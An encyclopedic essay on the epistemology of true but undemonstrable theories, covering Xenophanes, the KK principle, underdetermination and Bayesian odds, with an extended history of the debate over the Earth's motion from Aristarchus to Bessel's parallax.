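# Correct theories that cannot be shown to be correct: judging confidence when no experiment is possible

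## Holding a true theory and knowing that it is true

A person can hold a true theory, even for good reasons, without being able to show that it is true or tell how far to trust it. This problem belongs to epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge. It is hardest when nobody can run an experiment that would settle the question, as in work on the distant past, on energies no machine can reach, or on catastrophes nobody would want to cause. One of the oldest statements of the problem is a four-line fragment by Xenophanes of Colophon, a travelling Greek poet of the late sixth and early fifth centuries BCE.

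In fragment B34, Xenophanes writes that no man has seen, or ever will see, the clear truth about the gods and all the things Xenophanes speaks of. Even someone who happened to describe matters exactly as they are would not know that he had done so. People have opinion or conjecture, which Xenophanes calls *dokos*.

The philosopher of science Karl Popper (1902–1994) held that scientists learn by proposing conjectures and trying to refute them, and he claimed Xenophanes as a predecessor. Popper's translation of Xenophanes' fragment B34 ends with the line "For all is but a woven web of guesses". Attfield writes in *Popper and Xenophanes* that Popper found in the fragment a distinction between truth, which depends only on the facts, and certainty, which is a state of the believer. On this reading, a person can say something perfectly true and still lack sufficient reasons for it. Popper denied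 that this made Xenophanes a sceptic. He pointed to fragment B18, where people who keep seeking come to know things better over time, and to B35, where Xenophanes recommends some conjectures as resembling the truth.

The ancient sceptics disagreed. They preserved the lines by quoting them, and they honoured Xenophanes as the founder of their school. Recent interpreters mostly reject the sceptics' reading, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Xenophanes*, but they disagree about what should replace it. Some think he denied only that people can perceive the truth directly. Others think he allowed certainty in theology but only probability in natural science, or that he was a fallibilist, someone who thinks error is always possible. The encyclopedia's own argument is based on the word *saphes*, "clear". The historian Herodotus used it for what a traveller can confirm by seeing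 it himself. He wanted sure knowledge about the age of the god Heracles, so he sailed to Tyre and looked at the temple there. Nobody can check claims about the gods themselves by going to see them, or inspect all places and times to confirm that a single substance underlies everything, as some of Xenophanes' predecessors had taught.

This reading is narrower than Popper's because it does not question knowledge of temples and denies certainty only where observation cannot reach. It also has somewhat better support in the text, since it rests on how another Ionian writer used the key word, whereas Popper's "woven web" has no counterpart in the encyclopedia's plainer translation, in which opinion is "allotted to all". The encyclopedia also reads B18 less optimistically than Popper does. No other fragment shares B18's apparent optimism, so Xenophanes may have been praising inquiry rather than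 predicting progress. Attfield accepts most of Popper's interpretation but objects to the word "guesses", because a theory is no longer a guess once there is reason to believe it is closer to the truth than another, whether or not it amounts to knowledge.

### True opinion, knowledge and proof

Xenophanes' lines could describe people in several different situations. One has found the truth by luck. Another knows something but does not know that she knows it. A third knows something and is sure that she knows it, but has no way to show this to anyone else. Discussions of untestable theories often fail to distinguish these cases.

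Plato gave the standard example of being right without knowledge in his dialogue the *Meno*. Socrates imagines a guide on the road to Larissa, a city in northern Greece. A man who has never made the journey but has the right opinion about the road will get his party there as surely as a man who knows the way. Socrates concludes that right opinion "is just as useful as knowledge", in Lamb's translation on the classical text site Perseids. Meno replies that the man with knowledge will always find the way and the man with opinion only sometimes. Socrates answers by comparing true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, a legendary sculptor whose figures could move and ran off unless they were tied down. True opinions also run off until their owner "makes them fast with causal reasoning". In the translation that the philosopher Sally Haslanger set for her students in *Text Analysis Presentation*,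 he ties them down with "an account of the reason why". A guide who guessed the right fork will arrive if he keeps to it, but he has no reason to give a stranger who insists on the other fork, and he may well turn back.

Herodotus had the opposite problem at Tyre. He had excellent grounds for believing that the temple stood there, because he had seen it, but a reader in Athens had only his word. His knowledge was not demonstrable. A theory is demonstrable when its holder can lay out the grounds for it so that a competent doubter would have to accept it. Grounds can fail this test because they are private, as an eyewitness's are, or because the doubter has seen all the same data but rejects an assumption that connects the data to the theory.

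### Knowing that one knows

Second-order knowledge is knowledge that one knows something. A much-discussed example of someone who lacks it is the unconfident examinee, which *Very Improbable Knowing* (Williamson, 2013) takes from an older paper by Colin Radford. A man answers questions on English history and thinks he is guessing. His answers are right, and they come from lessons he has forgotten having. Many philosophers say that he knows the history but does not know that he knows it. Others deny that he knows it at all, because he can see no reason for his answers.

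The disagreement stems from the KK principle, the principle that whoever knows something also knows that they know it. Jaakko Hintikka defended it in 1962, in one of the first formal logics of knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* reconstructs his argument as being about a demanding kind of knowledge that requires conclusive evidence, which is evidence so strong that no later inquiry could give a reason to stop believing. If a person's evidence left open the possibility that she does not know, later inquiry might reveal that she does not. That would be a reason to stop believing, so her evidence would not have been conclusive. Hintikka thought that many philosophers used this concept of knowledge, but he criticised it on Popperian grounds, because conclusive evidence ends discussion and inquiry ought to keep discussion open.

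Timothy Williamson's argument against KK starts from ordinary inexact perception. Mr Magoo judges the height of a 100-inch tree by eye and can err by an inch either way. Dutant sets out the full reasoning in *Inexact Knowledge, Margin for Error and Positive Introspection*. The argument depends on a margin for error. If a tree is one inch taller than some height, Magoo cannot know that it is not that height, because he could easily have made the same judgement about the shorter tree and been wrong. Equivalently, whenever Magoo knows that the tree is not a given height, it is not one inch taller than that height either. Suppose that Magoo has thought about his eyesight and knows this rule, and that he draws the consequences of what he knows.

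1. Magoo knows that the tree is not 0 inches tall.
2. By the KK principle, he knows that he knows this.
3. By the margin rule, he knows that if he knows the tree is not 0 inches tall, it is not 1 inch tall.
4. Combining the last two steps, he knows that the tree is not 1 inch tall.
5. The same reasoning carries him from 1 inch to 2, from 2 to 3, and after a hundred rounds to the knowledge that the tree is not 100 inches tall.

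But the tree is 100 inches tall, and nobody can know a falsehood. At least one assumption must be false, and Williamson rejects KK. In his model, each further level of knowledge requires another inch of margin. Magoo knows that the tree is not 98 inches tall, since 98 lies outside the range from 99 to 101. He does not know that he knows this, because for all he knows the tree is 99 inches tall, and then he could not rule out 98. He does know that he knows it is not 97. Even his knowledge that the tree is not 0 inches tall fails at the hundredth level, a consequence Dutant finds hard to believe.

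Williamson later attached probabilities to such cases. For example, someone stands at one of three marks in a row, and her eyesight cannot separate neighbouring marks. At the left-hand mark she can rule out the right-hand one, so she knows that she is not there. At the middle mark she could rule out nothing. From the left she cannot tell the left from the middle, so if the marks were equally probable to begin with, the probability on her evidence that she knows she is not on the right is one half. If the single middle position is replaced with ninety-nine positions that she cannot tell apart, that probability drops to one in a hundred, even though she still knows that she is not on the right.

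Dutant, building on work by Joseph Halpern, replies to the tree argument that the margin applies to Magoo's estimate, not to the tree's height. If Magoo estimates 100 inches, he cannot rule out 99, 100 or 101. Suppose the tree is 100 inches tall and he estimates 99. He would never estimate 99 inches for a 101-inch tree, so he can know that the tree is not 101 inches tall, although under Williamson's rule he could not. The step from "he knows it is not 99" to "it is not 100" then no longer holds, so the chain of inferences cannot start. *Mr. Magoo's mistake* (2008) also locates the fault in the key premise, which is ambiguous and, when properly stated, does not refute KK.

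This defeats the proof but does not establish the principle. On Dutant's account, KK holds only for someone who is aware of exactly what she estimated. If Magoo can be wrong by an inch about what he estimated, he may estimate 100 inches, and so know that the tree is not 98 inches tall, but be unable to rule out that he estimated 99. An estimate of 99 would not have given him that knowledge.

*Abominable KK Failures*, by Dorst, defends KK more directly. Suppose that Kim can know that Padua is in Italy but cannot know that she can know it, and that she is certain of exactly what she is in a position to know. She is then certain that Padua is in Italy but leaves it open that she does not know this. Anyone in that state should be certain of the conditional "If I don't know it, Padua's in Italy", which would sound absurd if she said it. Dorst takes the absurdity as evidence that the state is impossible,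 and argues that opponents of KK have no good alternative explanation of it. He concedes that KK is unpopular.

The dispute matters in scientific practice when a researcher cannot tell, even after careful reflection, whether she knows her theory to be true. If KK is true, she does not know that the theory is true. If KK is false, she may still know it, and her uncertainty about whether she knows does not prove that the theory lacks adequate support.

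### Evidence that fits more than one theory

Often a researcher who holds a true theory cannot tell that it is true because the available evidence also fits one or more incompatible theories. This is called underdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. She could not have bought six oranges, but the total alone does not show whether she bought one orange and eight apples, two oranges and six apples, or some other combination.

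The French physicist Pierre Duhem described one form of the problem in the early twentieth century. A hypothesis yields a prediction only when combined with other assumptions about instruments, surrounding conditions and further laws. If the prediction fails, the physicist learns that at least one of these assumptions or the hypothesis is false, but not which one. Duhem's example was Léon Foucault's measurement of the speed of light in air and in water. The theory that light consists of particles implied that it travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the opposite. Foucault found that light travels faster in air. Duhem held that this result refuted, as a whole, the system of optics that Newton and his successors had built on particles, but left open whether the error was in the particle hypothesis itself or in some assumption about how water acts on the particles.

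Astronomers twice had to choose between doubting Newton's theory and doubting the assumed number of planets. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that the theory predicted, they kept the theory and dropped the assumption that the solar system had only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth planet would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit also departed from prediction, and astronomers again proposed an unseen planet, which they called Vulcan. But Vulcan did not exist. Newton's theory was at fault, and a satisfactory explanation came only with Einstein's general relativity. Astronomers could not have told from the failed predictions alone that a missing planet caused the first and a flaw in the theory caused the second.

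In the middle of the twentieth century the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point to all knowledge. He argued that beliefs form a web that touches experience only at its edges, and that a person can keep any single belief by changing enough of the others. Someone who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street but sees none can give up that belief, decide that he is on a different street, or, as a last resort, conclude that he is hallucinating. Larry Laudan objected in 1990 that this shows only that people can hold on to any belief, not that it is always reasonable to do so. He argued that accepted principles of good reasoning rule out most of the changes needed to keep a belief. Quine's defenders answer that those principles are also part of the web and open to revision. Laudan's distinction still matters for demonstrability, because a doubter's position can be logically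 consistent without being reasonable.

Duhem also noticed that even if Foucault had conclusively refuted the particle theory of light, he would not have proved the wave theory, because light might be something else. This difficulty arises because rival theories can fit the same data, not because it is unclear what to blame when a prediction fails. Similarly, infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and each new point rules out infinitely many of them but leaves infinitely many more.

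Underdetermination of this kind is transient if obtainable evidence could distinguish the theories, and permanent if their predictions coincide or can be made too close for any available test to separate. Bas van Fraassen illustrates the permanent kind with Newton's belief that the universe as a whole is at rest. Newton's laws yield the same observations if the whole universe drifts at a constant speed in some direction, so no measurement within the theory could count for or against that belief. Kyle Stanford replies that a sensible Newtonian can drop the claim about absolute rest and lose nothing of value.

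Philosophers disagree about how common such cases are. Philip Kitcher and others see no reason to suspend belief in a good theory until someone produces an actual rival. Laudan and Jarrett Leplin add that two theories with the same observable consequences now may differ in them later, when instruments improve or background assumptions change. John Earman counters with serious examples from cosmology. Even transient underdetermination can weaken the case for believing a theory if it keeps recurring through unconceived alternatives, which are theories that nobody has yet thought of and that fit the evidence as well as the accepted one.

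### Bayes' rule and evidence that does not discriminate

Probability theory makes it possible to say exactly how much a piece of evidence contributes to a choice between rivals. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that obeys the rules of probability. Bayes' rule states how evidence *E* should change the credences in two theories *A* and *B*, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

P(*A* | *E*) / P(*B* | *E*) = [P(*A*) / P(*B*)] × [P(*E* | *A*) / P(*E* | *B*)]

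The left side is the odds of *A* against *B* given the evidence. The first ratio on the right is the odds before the evidence. The second, the likelihood ratio, compares how probable the evidence is under each theory.

Suppose a scientist thinks *A* is three times as probable as *B*, and both theories give the observed result a probability of 0.8. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.8 = 1, so the odds stay at 3 to 1. Fifty more results of the same sort would still leave them at 3 to 1. If *B* had given the result a probability of 0.1, the ratio would have been 8 and the odds would have risen to 24 to 1.

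Shared success can still raise confidence in both theories. Suppose there is a third theory, *C*, and the starting credences are 0.30 for *A*, 0.10 for *B* and 0.60 for *C*. *A* and *B* again give the result a probability of 0.8, while *C* gives it 0.2. After the result, the credence is about 0.55 in *A*, 0.18 in *B* and 0.27 in *C*. *A* has nearly doubled and overtaken *C*, but the odds of *A* against *B* are still 3 to 1. A theory can therefore deserve more confidence with each successful prediction without becoming more probable relative to a rival that made the same predictions.

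When rival theories make the same predictions, their relative odds depend entirely on their starting odds, which have to come from something other than those predictions. Scientists often appeal to theoretical virtues such as simplicity. Laudan and Leplin mention a different source of support, a more general theory that has independent evidence behind it and from which one of the rivals may follow. Two theories with identical observable consequences can therefore still differ in how well the evidence as a whole supports them.

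Nearly equal predictions are almost as unhelpful as equal ones for deciding between two theories. Suppose *A* gives a result a probability of 0.80 and *B* gives it 0.79. If *A* is true, it takes on average about 7,500 independent trials to raise the odds in its favour tenfold, and an event that can happen only once provides just one.

Not everyone accepts probabilities for unprecedented events. Frequentists define probability by how often something has happened, and these events have no record to count. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, report that nearly all researchers on human extinction therefore use Bayesian credences, though some policymakers, particularly in public health, distrust them. Bayes' rule only updates an existing credence, so when there is no earlier information, the first credence must come from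 some other method.

### Why an experiment may be impossible

The simplest reason a true theory may be impossible to confirm is that the event it describes is over. Nobody can rerun the formation of the Earth, so geologists and palaeontologists have to reason from traces. Philosophers disagree about how much this limits them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Cleland among those who think underdetermination is a less serious threat to the historical sciences than to experimental ones such as particle physics, and Turner among those who think it is a more serious one. A large event scatters many traces, any of which may turn up later, and this supports Cleland's view. But time also destroys some traces so completely that no better instrument could recover them, which supports Turner's.

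Other theories concern things that exist now but are out of reach. Sometimes the limit is practical, as when a particle accelerator has too little energy to produce the predicted effect but a stronger one might someday produce it. In other cases the limit is one of principle, as in Earman's cosmological example. General relativity permits universes that differ in overall shape but look the same to every observer within them, because the light that would reveal the difference would never reach an observer, even one who lived forever.

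Some events do not allow a second attempt. In *Long-Term Consequences of and Prospects for Recovery from Nuclear War*, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1986) compared nuclear war with civilian space flight, a field with excellent engineers and strong incentives to avoid embarrassment. Rockets still failed, including an Ariane that blew up in front of the French president. Space agencies can study a failure and launch again, but Sagan argued that there can be only one nuclear war, so planners will have little chance to learn from experience which of their assumptions were wrong.

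Finally, testing a theory may mean causing the disaster it predicts. In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, Sagan (1983) wrote that the long-term consequences of nuclear war cannot be verified by experiment, "at least not more than once". Rowe and Beard trace a broader and better-known version of the remark, about all theories that involve the end of the world, to his television appearance on 31 October 1983. If someone takes the risk and the world survives, the survivors have evidence against the theory, or at least against its application to that occasion, but if the theory is right, few people or none remain to record the result. Sagan nevertheless opened his article by demanding "higher standards of evidence" for apocalyptic predictions than for claims with less at stake, and he thought people resisted such predictions partly because they are necessarily theoretical.

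## The motion of the Earth before it could be measured

Aristarchus of Samos, a Greek astronomer of the third century BCE, proposed that the Earth travels round the Sun. His book on the subject is lost, and the best account of it comes from his younger contemporary Archimedes. Aristarchus was right about the Earth, but his theory implied that the stars should appear to shift over a year, and nobody measured that shift until 1838.

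The shift is called parallax. A finger held at arm's length seems to jump against the far wall when the viewer closes one eye and opens the other. In the same way, an astronomer on a moving Earth sees a star in January and in July from two places that are twice the Earth-Sun distance apart, and the star's direction should change slightly. Astronomers define a star's annual parallax, *p*, as half the total change. It equals the angle that the Earth-Sun distance would span for someone looking from the star, so for small angles measured in radians the star's distance *d*, counted in Earth-Sun distances, is

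*d* = 1 / *p*

One arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree, or 1/3,438 of a radian. If a star's parallax is below one arcminute, the star must be more than about 3,400 times as far away as the Sun.

Naked-eye astronomers found no stellar parallax. According to Archimedes, Aristarchus supposed that the sphere of the stars was so large that the Earth's orbit was like a point beside it. Nicolaus Copernicus explained the missing parallax in the same way when he revived the theory in 1543. Saturn, the farthest planet then known, is only about ten times as far away as the Sun, so both men had to assume a huge empty gap beyond it. The assumption was true, but the missing parallax was no evidence for it, because a stationary Earth would also produce no parallax.

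### Tycho's system and the size of the stars

The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe (1546–1601) ran the best observatory of his time and could measure a star's position to within about an arcminute. He proposed that the Moon and the Sun circle a stationary Earth while the other planets circle the Sun. This system gives the same planetary positions as Copernicus's. The direction in which Mars appears depends only on its position relative to the Earth. If the Earth in Copernicus's system is held still, the Sun circles it once a year and carries the planets' orbits along, and every distance and angle between these bodies stays the same. Astronomers could distinguish the two systems only by observing the stars, and Copernicus had placed the stars too far away for that to work, as the Vatican Observatory points out.

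Tycho also had a strong objection to such distant stars. To the naked eye a star looks like a tiny disc, and Tycho measured these discs. He found that bright, first-magnitude stars were about two arcminutes wide, a fifteenth of the Moon's apparent width, and that third-magnitude stars were a little over one arcminute wide. A star's real width is its apparent width in radians multiplied by its distance. Graney (2011), in *Regarding how Tycho Brahe noted the absurdity of the Copernican Theory*, works out the real widths from these measurements. In Tycho's system the stars could lie just beyond Saturn, at about 12.5 Earth-Sun distances, and a first-magnitude star would be about 80 per cent as wide as the Sun. For the Copernican system, Graney takes one arcminute as the whole six-month shift, so the parallax is half an arcminute and the stars are 6,875 Earth-Sun distances away. A third-magnitude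 star would then be 240 times as wide as the Sun and slightly wider than the Earth's entire orbit. Taking one arcminute as the parallax itself would halve the distance and the width, but the star would still be 120 times as wide as the Sun.

At the end of the seventeenth century, Christiaan Huygens called this Tycho's "principal argument" against Copernicus, as *Whence Tycho's Case against Copernicus?* (2023) reports. Copernicans had no good reply. Christoph Rothmann, a German astronomer who corresponded with Tycho, asked what was absurd about a star as large as the Earth's orbit, since a great king deserves a great palace and God is infinite. Tycho answered that nature everywhere else shows proportion. Rothmann's reply was impossible to refute, but it would have justified stars of any size. Johannes Kepler, a Copernican of the next generation, gave the objection a chapter of his *De Stella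 Nova* in 1606, according to *Of Mites and Men* (2018). But a Copernican who trusted the measurements had little choice but to accept giant stars, as *The Starry Universe of Johannes Kepler* (2019) explains.

The discs were an optical illusion. Stars are so far away that they are practically points, and the eye spreads their light into a disc. Tycho's geometry was correct and his measurements were careful, but he had no way of knowing that he was measuring this spread of light rather than the stars themselves.

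### What the phases of Venus showed

In 1610 Galileo saw through his telescope that Venus has phases like the Moon's. In the Earth-centred model of the Greek astronomer Ptolemy, which had prevailed since the second century, Venus moves on a small circle that stays between the Earth and the Sun. Its sunlit side would always face mostly away from the Earth, so it would never look nearly full. Galileo saw a large crescent when Venus was close to the Earth and a small round disc when it was on the far side of the Sun, which showed that Venus circles the Sun.

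But Venus also circles the Sun in Tycho's system, with the same phases at the same times. By Bayes' rule, observing those phases almost eliminated Ptolemy's system but did not change the odds between Copernicus's and Tycho's. Galileo's *Dialogue Concerning the Two Chief World Systems* (1632) compared Copernicus's system with Ptolemy's and left out Tycho's, which made the evidence for a moving Earth look more decisive than it was.

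### Bellarmine's standard of proof

On 12 April 1615, Cardinal Robert Bellarmine, a leading theologian of the Roman Inquisition, replied to the Carmelite friar Paolo Antonio Foscarini, who had sent him a defence of the Copernican theory. INTERS's *Letter to Paolo A. Foscarini, on Galileo’s Claim in favor of Heliocentrism*, an English version of the reply, distinguishes between showing that a moving Earth would account for what astronomers see and showing that the Earth really does move. Bellarmine thought that the first might be possible but had "very great doubts" about the second. If someone truly demonstrated the second, theologians would have to admit that they had misunderstood the passages of Scripture in which the Sun moves. Until then, "in case of doubt", the traditional reading stood.

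Bellarmine's distinction was sound, because Tycho's system and Copernicus's were incompatible but accounted for the same observations. But his rule for cases of doubt was to favor a stationary Earth on the authority of Scripture and the Church Fathers, and anyone who rejected that authority had no reason to follow it.

Galileo drafted an answer the same year, in *Galileo's Considerations on the Copernican Opinion*. He agreed that nobody should believe in the Earth's motion without a demonstration, and he was willing to see the Copernicans dismissed if they were "not more than ninety percent right". He also conceded that saving the appearances does not prove a theory true, but added that the accepted system could not save them at all, and that nobody can ask more of a theory than agreement with every appearance. This argument works against Ptolemy but not against Tycho, whose theory could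 claim the same agreement as Copernicus's.

Probably no astronomical evidence could have satisfied Bellarmine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Galileo Galilei*, he expected a scientific proof to start from causal principles already known to be true in general, and he regarded planetary theories as calculating devices that were not candidates for proof. Galileo needed an argument from physical causes, and he thought the tides gave him one.

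### Galileo's argument from the tides

Galileo reasoned that water in a basin sloshes only if the basin moves unevenly. The Earth's surface moves with both the daily rotation and the yearly revolution, which point the same way at midnight and opposite ways at noon. He concluded that each stretch of coast speeds up and slows down once a day, making the sea surge back and forth. In 1624 he told the nobleman Federico Cesi that tides would be impossible if the Earth stood still. Unlike the phases of Venus, the tides would have been evidence against Tycho as well as Ptolemy.

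Galileo's mechanism for the tides yields one high tide a day, but most coasts have two. He replied that the length and depth of each sea determined how often its water sloshed back and forth, and that the six-hour interval between high and low water was peculiar to the Mediterranean. In 1616 he claimed that the interval at Lisbon was twelve hours because, he said, the Atlantic was about twice as long as the Mediterranean. Lisbon actually has two high tides a day, and Galileo had learned of his error by 1619.

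Some historians accuse Galileo of clinging to his theory of the tides against the evidence. *Galileo and Buonamici on the Tides of the Sea* (Graney, 2024) partly defends him. In 1630 Giovanfrancesco Buonamici wrote to Galileo from Madrid that a Spanish navigation manual reported a single daily tide in parts of the East Indies. The report was true, but Galileo left it out of the *Dialogue*, perhaps by oversight. It would have given him the example he needed, but the main difficulty would have remained, because the Atlantic and the Mediterranean have the same tidal rhythm despite differing greatly in size. Another book that Buonamici recommended said that the ocean outside the Indies generally has two tides a day.

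High water also comes later each day, in step with the Moon, whereas Galileo's mechanism ties it to noon and midnight. Kepler had already attributed the tides to the Moon, but Galileo dismissed the idea as a belief in "occult properties". Isaac Newton later showed that Kepler was close to the truth. The Moon, and to a lesser extent the Sun, pulls more strongly on the near side of the Earth than on the far side, and this difference raises two bulges of water. According to PBS's *Galileo's Big Mistake*, Albert Einstein thought that Galileo's longing for a mechanical proof had misled him. Galileo may have sensed that his argument was weak, since INTERS's *The Notion of Scientific Proof in Galileo's Letter to Christina* notes that he did not claim "necessary demonstrations" for the arguments of the *Dialogue*.

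### Riccioli's verdict in 1651

The fullest contemporary assessment came from Giovanni Battista Riccioli, a Jesuit astronomer in Bologna. His *Almagestum Novum* of 1651 lists 49 arguments for the Earth's motion and 77 against, each with the other side's reply. Graney (2011), in *126 Arguments Concerning the Motion of the Earth*, shows that Riccioli rejected most of the arguments on both sides, some as plainly foolish, and based his verdict on the few he thought had no valid answer, all of which were against Copernicus. Later writers ridiculed him in the mistaken belief that he had decided the question by counting arguments.

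Riccioli gave most weight to the size of the stars. The telescope had not yet removed Tycho's objection, because a star seen through a small telescope still shows a neat disc, produced by light bending at the edge of the opening. Riccioli's discs were about a sixth as wide as Tycho's. But the telescope also improved the search for parallax by about the same factor, and none had been found, so the stars had to be about six times farther away if the Earth moved. The two changes cancelled out, and the stars still had to be enormous.

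Riccioli next argued that if the Earth rotated, a cannonball fired northward would drift to the east of its target, because places near the equator travel east faster than places farther north and the ball would keep its extra speed. A ball dropped from a tower would also land slightly to the east, because the top of the tower would move faster than its foot. Galileo had argued that no experiment on the Earth could reveal its motion, just as no experiment in a ship's cabin reveals whether the ship is sailing smoothly. The comparison does not cover these cases, because the ship moves in a straight line and the Earth turns. Riccioli believed that the best gunners could put a shot into the muzzle of an enemy cannon, and he inferred that they would have noticed any drift.

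Both effects exist, but Riccioli overestimated how easy they were to see. In 1679 Newton suggested that Robert Hooke look for the eastward deflection in a fall of 20 or 30 yards. The deflection over that distance is one or two millimetres at London's latitude, and Hooke's trial failed. Riccioli correctly worked out what a rotating Earth implies, but he made a mistaken auxiliary assumption about the accuracy of artillery, as Tycho had about discs of light.

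As a Jesuit, Riccioli was not free to endorse Copernicus, so his verdict is weak evidence of what an impartial expert would have concluded. His arguments can still be judged on their merits, and the best were good by the standards of 1651. He called his preferred system, a variant of Tycho's, only the "least absurd".

### From Newton to Bessel

The objections to the Earth's motion failed one at a time. Jeremiah Horrocks had watched the Moon pass in front of the Pleiades and seen each star vanish instantly. If the discs that stars appear to have were real, the stars would have faded gradually as the Moon's edge crossed them. By the early eighteenth century, Edmond Halley was calling the apparent size of stars an "Optick Fallacy".

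Newton's *Principia* of 1687 replaced the physics that had made a moving Earth seem impossible. In Newton's theory, the Sun and the Earth attract each other and both circle their common centre of mass, which lies close to the Sun because the Sun is far heavier. Tycho's system required the Sun to circle the Earth instead. Falling bodies, the Moon and the tides independently supported Newton's theory, so it counted against Tycho's system before anyone had detected the Earth's motion by observing the stars.

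Astronomers first detected the Earth's motion during a failed search for parallax. In December 1725 Samuel Molyneux and James Bradley began to observe Gamma Draconis, a star that passes almost directly over London. Parallax would have carried it farthest south in December. Instead it was farthest south in March and farthest north in September, a difference of about 40 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Bradley announced the explanation in January 1729. An astronomer on a moving Earth has to tilt the telescope slightly in the direction of travel to catch the starlight, just as someone running through vertical rain has to tilt an umbrella forward. The tilt in radians is roughly the Earth's speed divided by the speed of light, about 1/10,000, or 20 arcseconds. Its direction changes through the year as the Earth's direction of travel changes. This effect, the aberration of starlight,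 is equally large for near and distant stars, so it shows that the Earth moves but not how far away any star is. Bradley found no parallax and concluded that Gamma Draconis was more than 400,000 times as distant as the Sun.

A follower of Tycho could still have given every star a small yearly motion that imitated aberration. Tulodziecki, in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues* (2025), observes that repairs like this can make temporary underdetermination effectively permanent, as one tie between theories follows another. This one would have required thousands of stars to share a one-year cycle for no reason.

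Parallax remained hard to establish because several astronomers had announced values that turned out to be imaginary, as MacTutor's *Parallax* recounts. Friedrich Bessel measured the position of the star 61 Cygni against faint neighbours that were probably much farther away, so that most disturbances affected all of them alike. Wilhelm Struve had already used this method to publish a preliminary value for Vega in 1837. In 1838 Bessel obtained a parallax of 0.314 arcseconds for 61 Cygni; the modern value is 0.286, according to UNLV's *Friedrich Bessel*. Bessel's figure puts the star about 657,000 times as far away as the Sun. The angle he measured is nearly 200 times smaller than the arcminute that limited Tycho's observations.

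Bessel's result still needed checking. In a reply catalogued as *Copy letter, from Sir John Herschel to Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel*, John Herschel asked whether Bessel had allowed properly for temperature. This was a fair question because the observations had to run through hot summer nights and cold winter ones, as the Max Planck Institute for Radio Astronomy's *The Distances of the Stars* (2020) explains. Thomas Henderson's parallax for Alpha Centauri followed in January 1839.

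### What the early Copernicans had to go on

The systems of Copernicus, Tycho and Ptolemy are a clear case of transient underdetermination. Carrier notes in *Underdetermination as an Epistemological Test Tube* that in the late sixteenth century all three gave the planets' motions with roughly the same accuracy. Because the data did not separate the systems, astronomers who chose between them had to rely on theoretical virtues such as simplicity, unity, explanatory reach and coherence with established knowledge.

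The best case for Copernicus came from retrograde motion, when a planet occasionally seems to stop and travel backwards for a while. In his system an outer planet does this when the faster Earth overtakes it, so the reversal happens when the planet is opposite the Sun in the sky and at its nearest and brightest. Ptolemy could reproduce all of this, but he had to adjust each planet's motion separately to match the Sun's.

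This advantage supports the view that explanatory virtues indicate truth and are more than a matter of taste. Suppose a flexible theory gave each of ten possible patterns a probability of 0.1, while a rigid theory allowed only the pattern that astronomers observe. The observation then favours the rigid theory by 10 to 1. Realists, who hold that successful scientific theories are at least approximately true, defend explanatory virtues more generally as signs of truth.

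The same reasoning doesn't favour Copernicus over Tycho, whose system explains retrograde motion in the same way. Tycho's system also fitted the accepted physics of Aristotle, in which heavy things fall towards the centre of the universe and the Earth rests there. Carrier concludes that astronomers around 1600 preferred it because it combined Copernicus's explanatory power with coherence with accepted physics. They applied two respectable virtues correctly but chose a false theory. As a defender of these virtues can point out, coherence is only as good a guide as the knowledge a theory has to fit, and after Newton it favoured a moving Earth. But an astronomer in 1600 could not have known which parts of his physics would later be rejected.

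Those who think the virtues are merely convenient can point out that the two sides never agreed about simplicity. Philips Lansbergen, a Dutch Copernican, thought Tycho's system was badly proportioned. Riccioli thought a universe of moderate-sized bodies, some of them moving fast, was more credible than one of giant bodies that moved slowly or not at all. Hooke doubted that the world had to be harmonious by human standards.

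Judging theories by their simplicity also raises a logical difficulty. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, points out that anyone can define a single quantity Ξ that equals zero exactly when all of a theory's laws hold. The theory then becomes the hypothesis Ξ = 0, and every theory is equally simple. Scorzato proposes counting only formulations whose basic quantities someone could measure directly, with an ordinary margin of error, and judging a theory by the simplest of those. This may preserve simplicity as an objective property, but it does not show that simpler theories are more often true, nor does Scorzato try to show this.

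Tulodziecki rejects the choice between treating theoretical virtues as signs of truth and treating them as mere conveniences. She argues that even an agreed list of truth-tracking virtues would settle few real disputes, because serious rivals all have virtues. On her "Epistemic Labour View", a virtue counts as epistemic, or evidence-related, when it helps scientists reach a goal they are actually pursuing, such as answering an open question. Whether it can decide between rival theories depends on the rivals and problems of the time, which can be established only by historical study. Her view fits the dispute over the Earth's motion better than either general position does. Explanatory power favoured a moving Earth over Ptolemy's system but not over Tycho's, and it became useful again when Kepler asked what moves the planets.

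### Did Kepler or Galileo know that the Earth moves?

Galileo had good reasons to reject Ptolemy's system, and he had shown that many everyday objections to a moving Earth failed. The mountains he saw on the Moon also weakened the old belief that heavy, earthly matter is unfit to travel through the heavens, which was one of Tycho's motives for keeping the Earth still. All this made the Earth's motion more credible, but it did not rule out Tycho's system, and the argument Galileo expected to rule it out was wrong. In the terms of Plato's *Meno*, he had a true opinion but did not know that the Earth moves, because he had tied his opinion down with the wrong explanation of why it was true.

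Kepler had better evidence than Galileo that the Earth moves. In 1619 he published the law that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun. The Earth, treated as a planet, fits the same proportion as the others. In Tycho's system the Sun has the same period and radius, but it circles the Earth while the planets circle the Sun, so its agreement with them is a coincidence. The Moon, which also circles the Earth, does not fit the proportion. This agreement was therefore more probable if Copernicus was right than if Tycho was, whereas the phases of Venus that Galileo observed were no more probable under Copernicus's system than under Tycho's.

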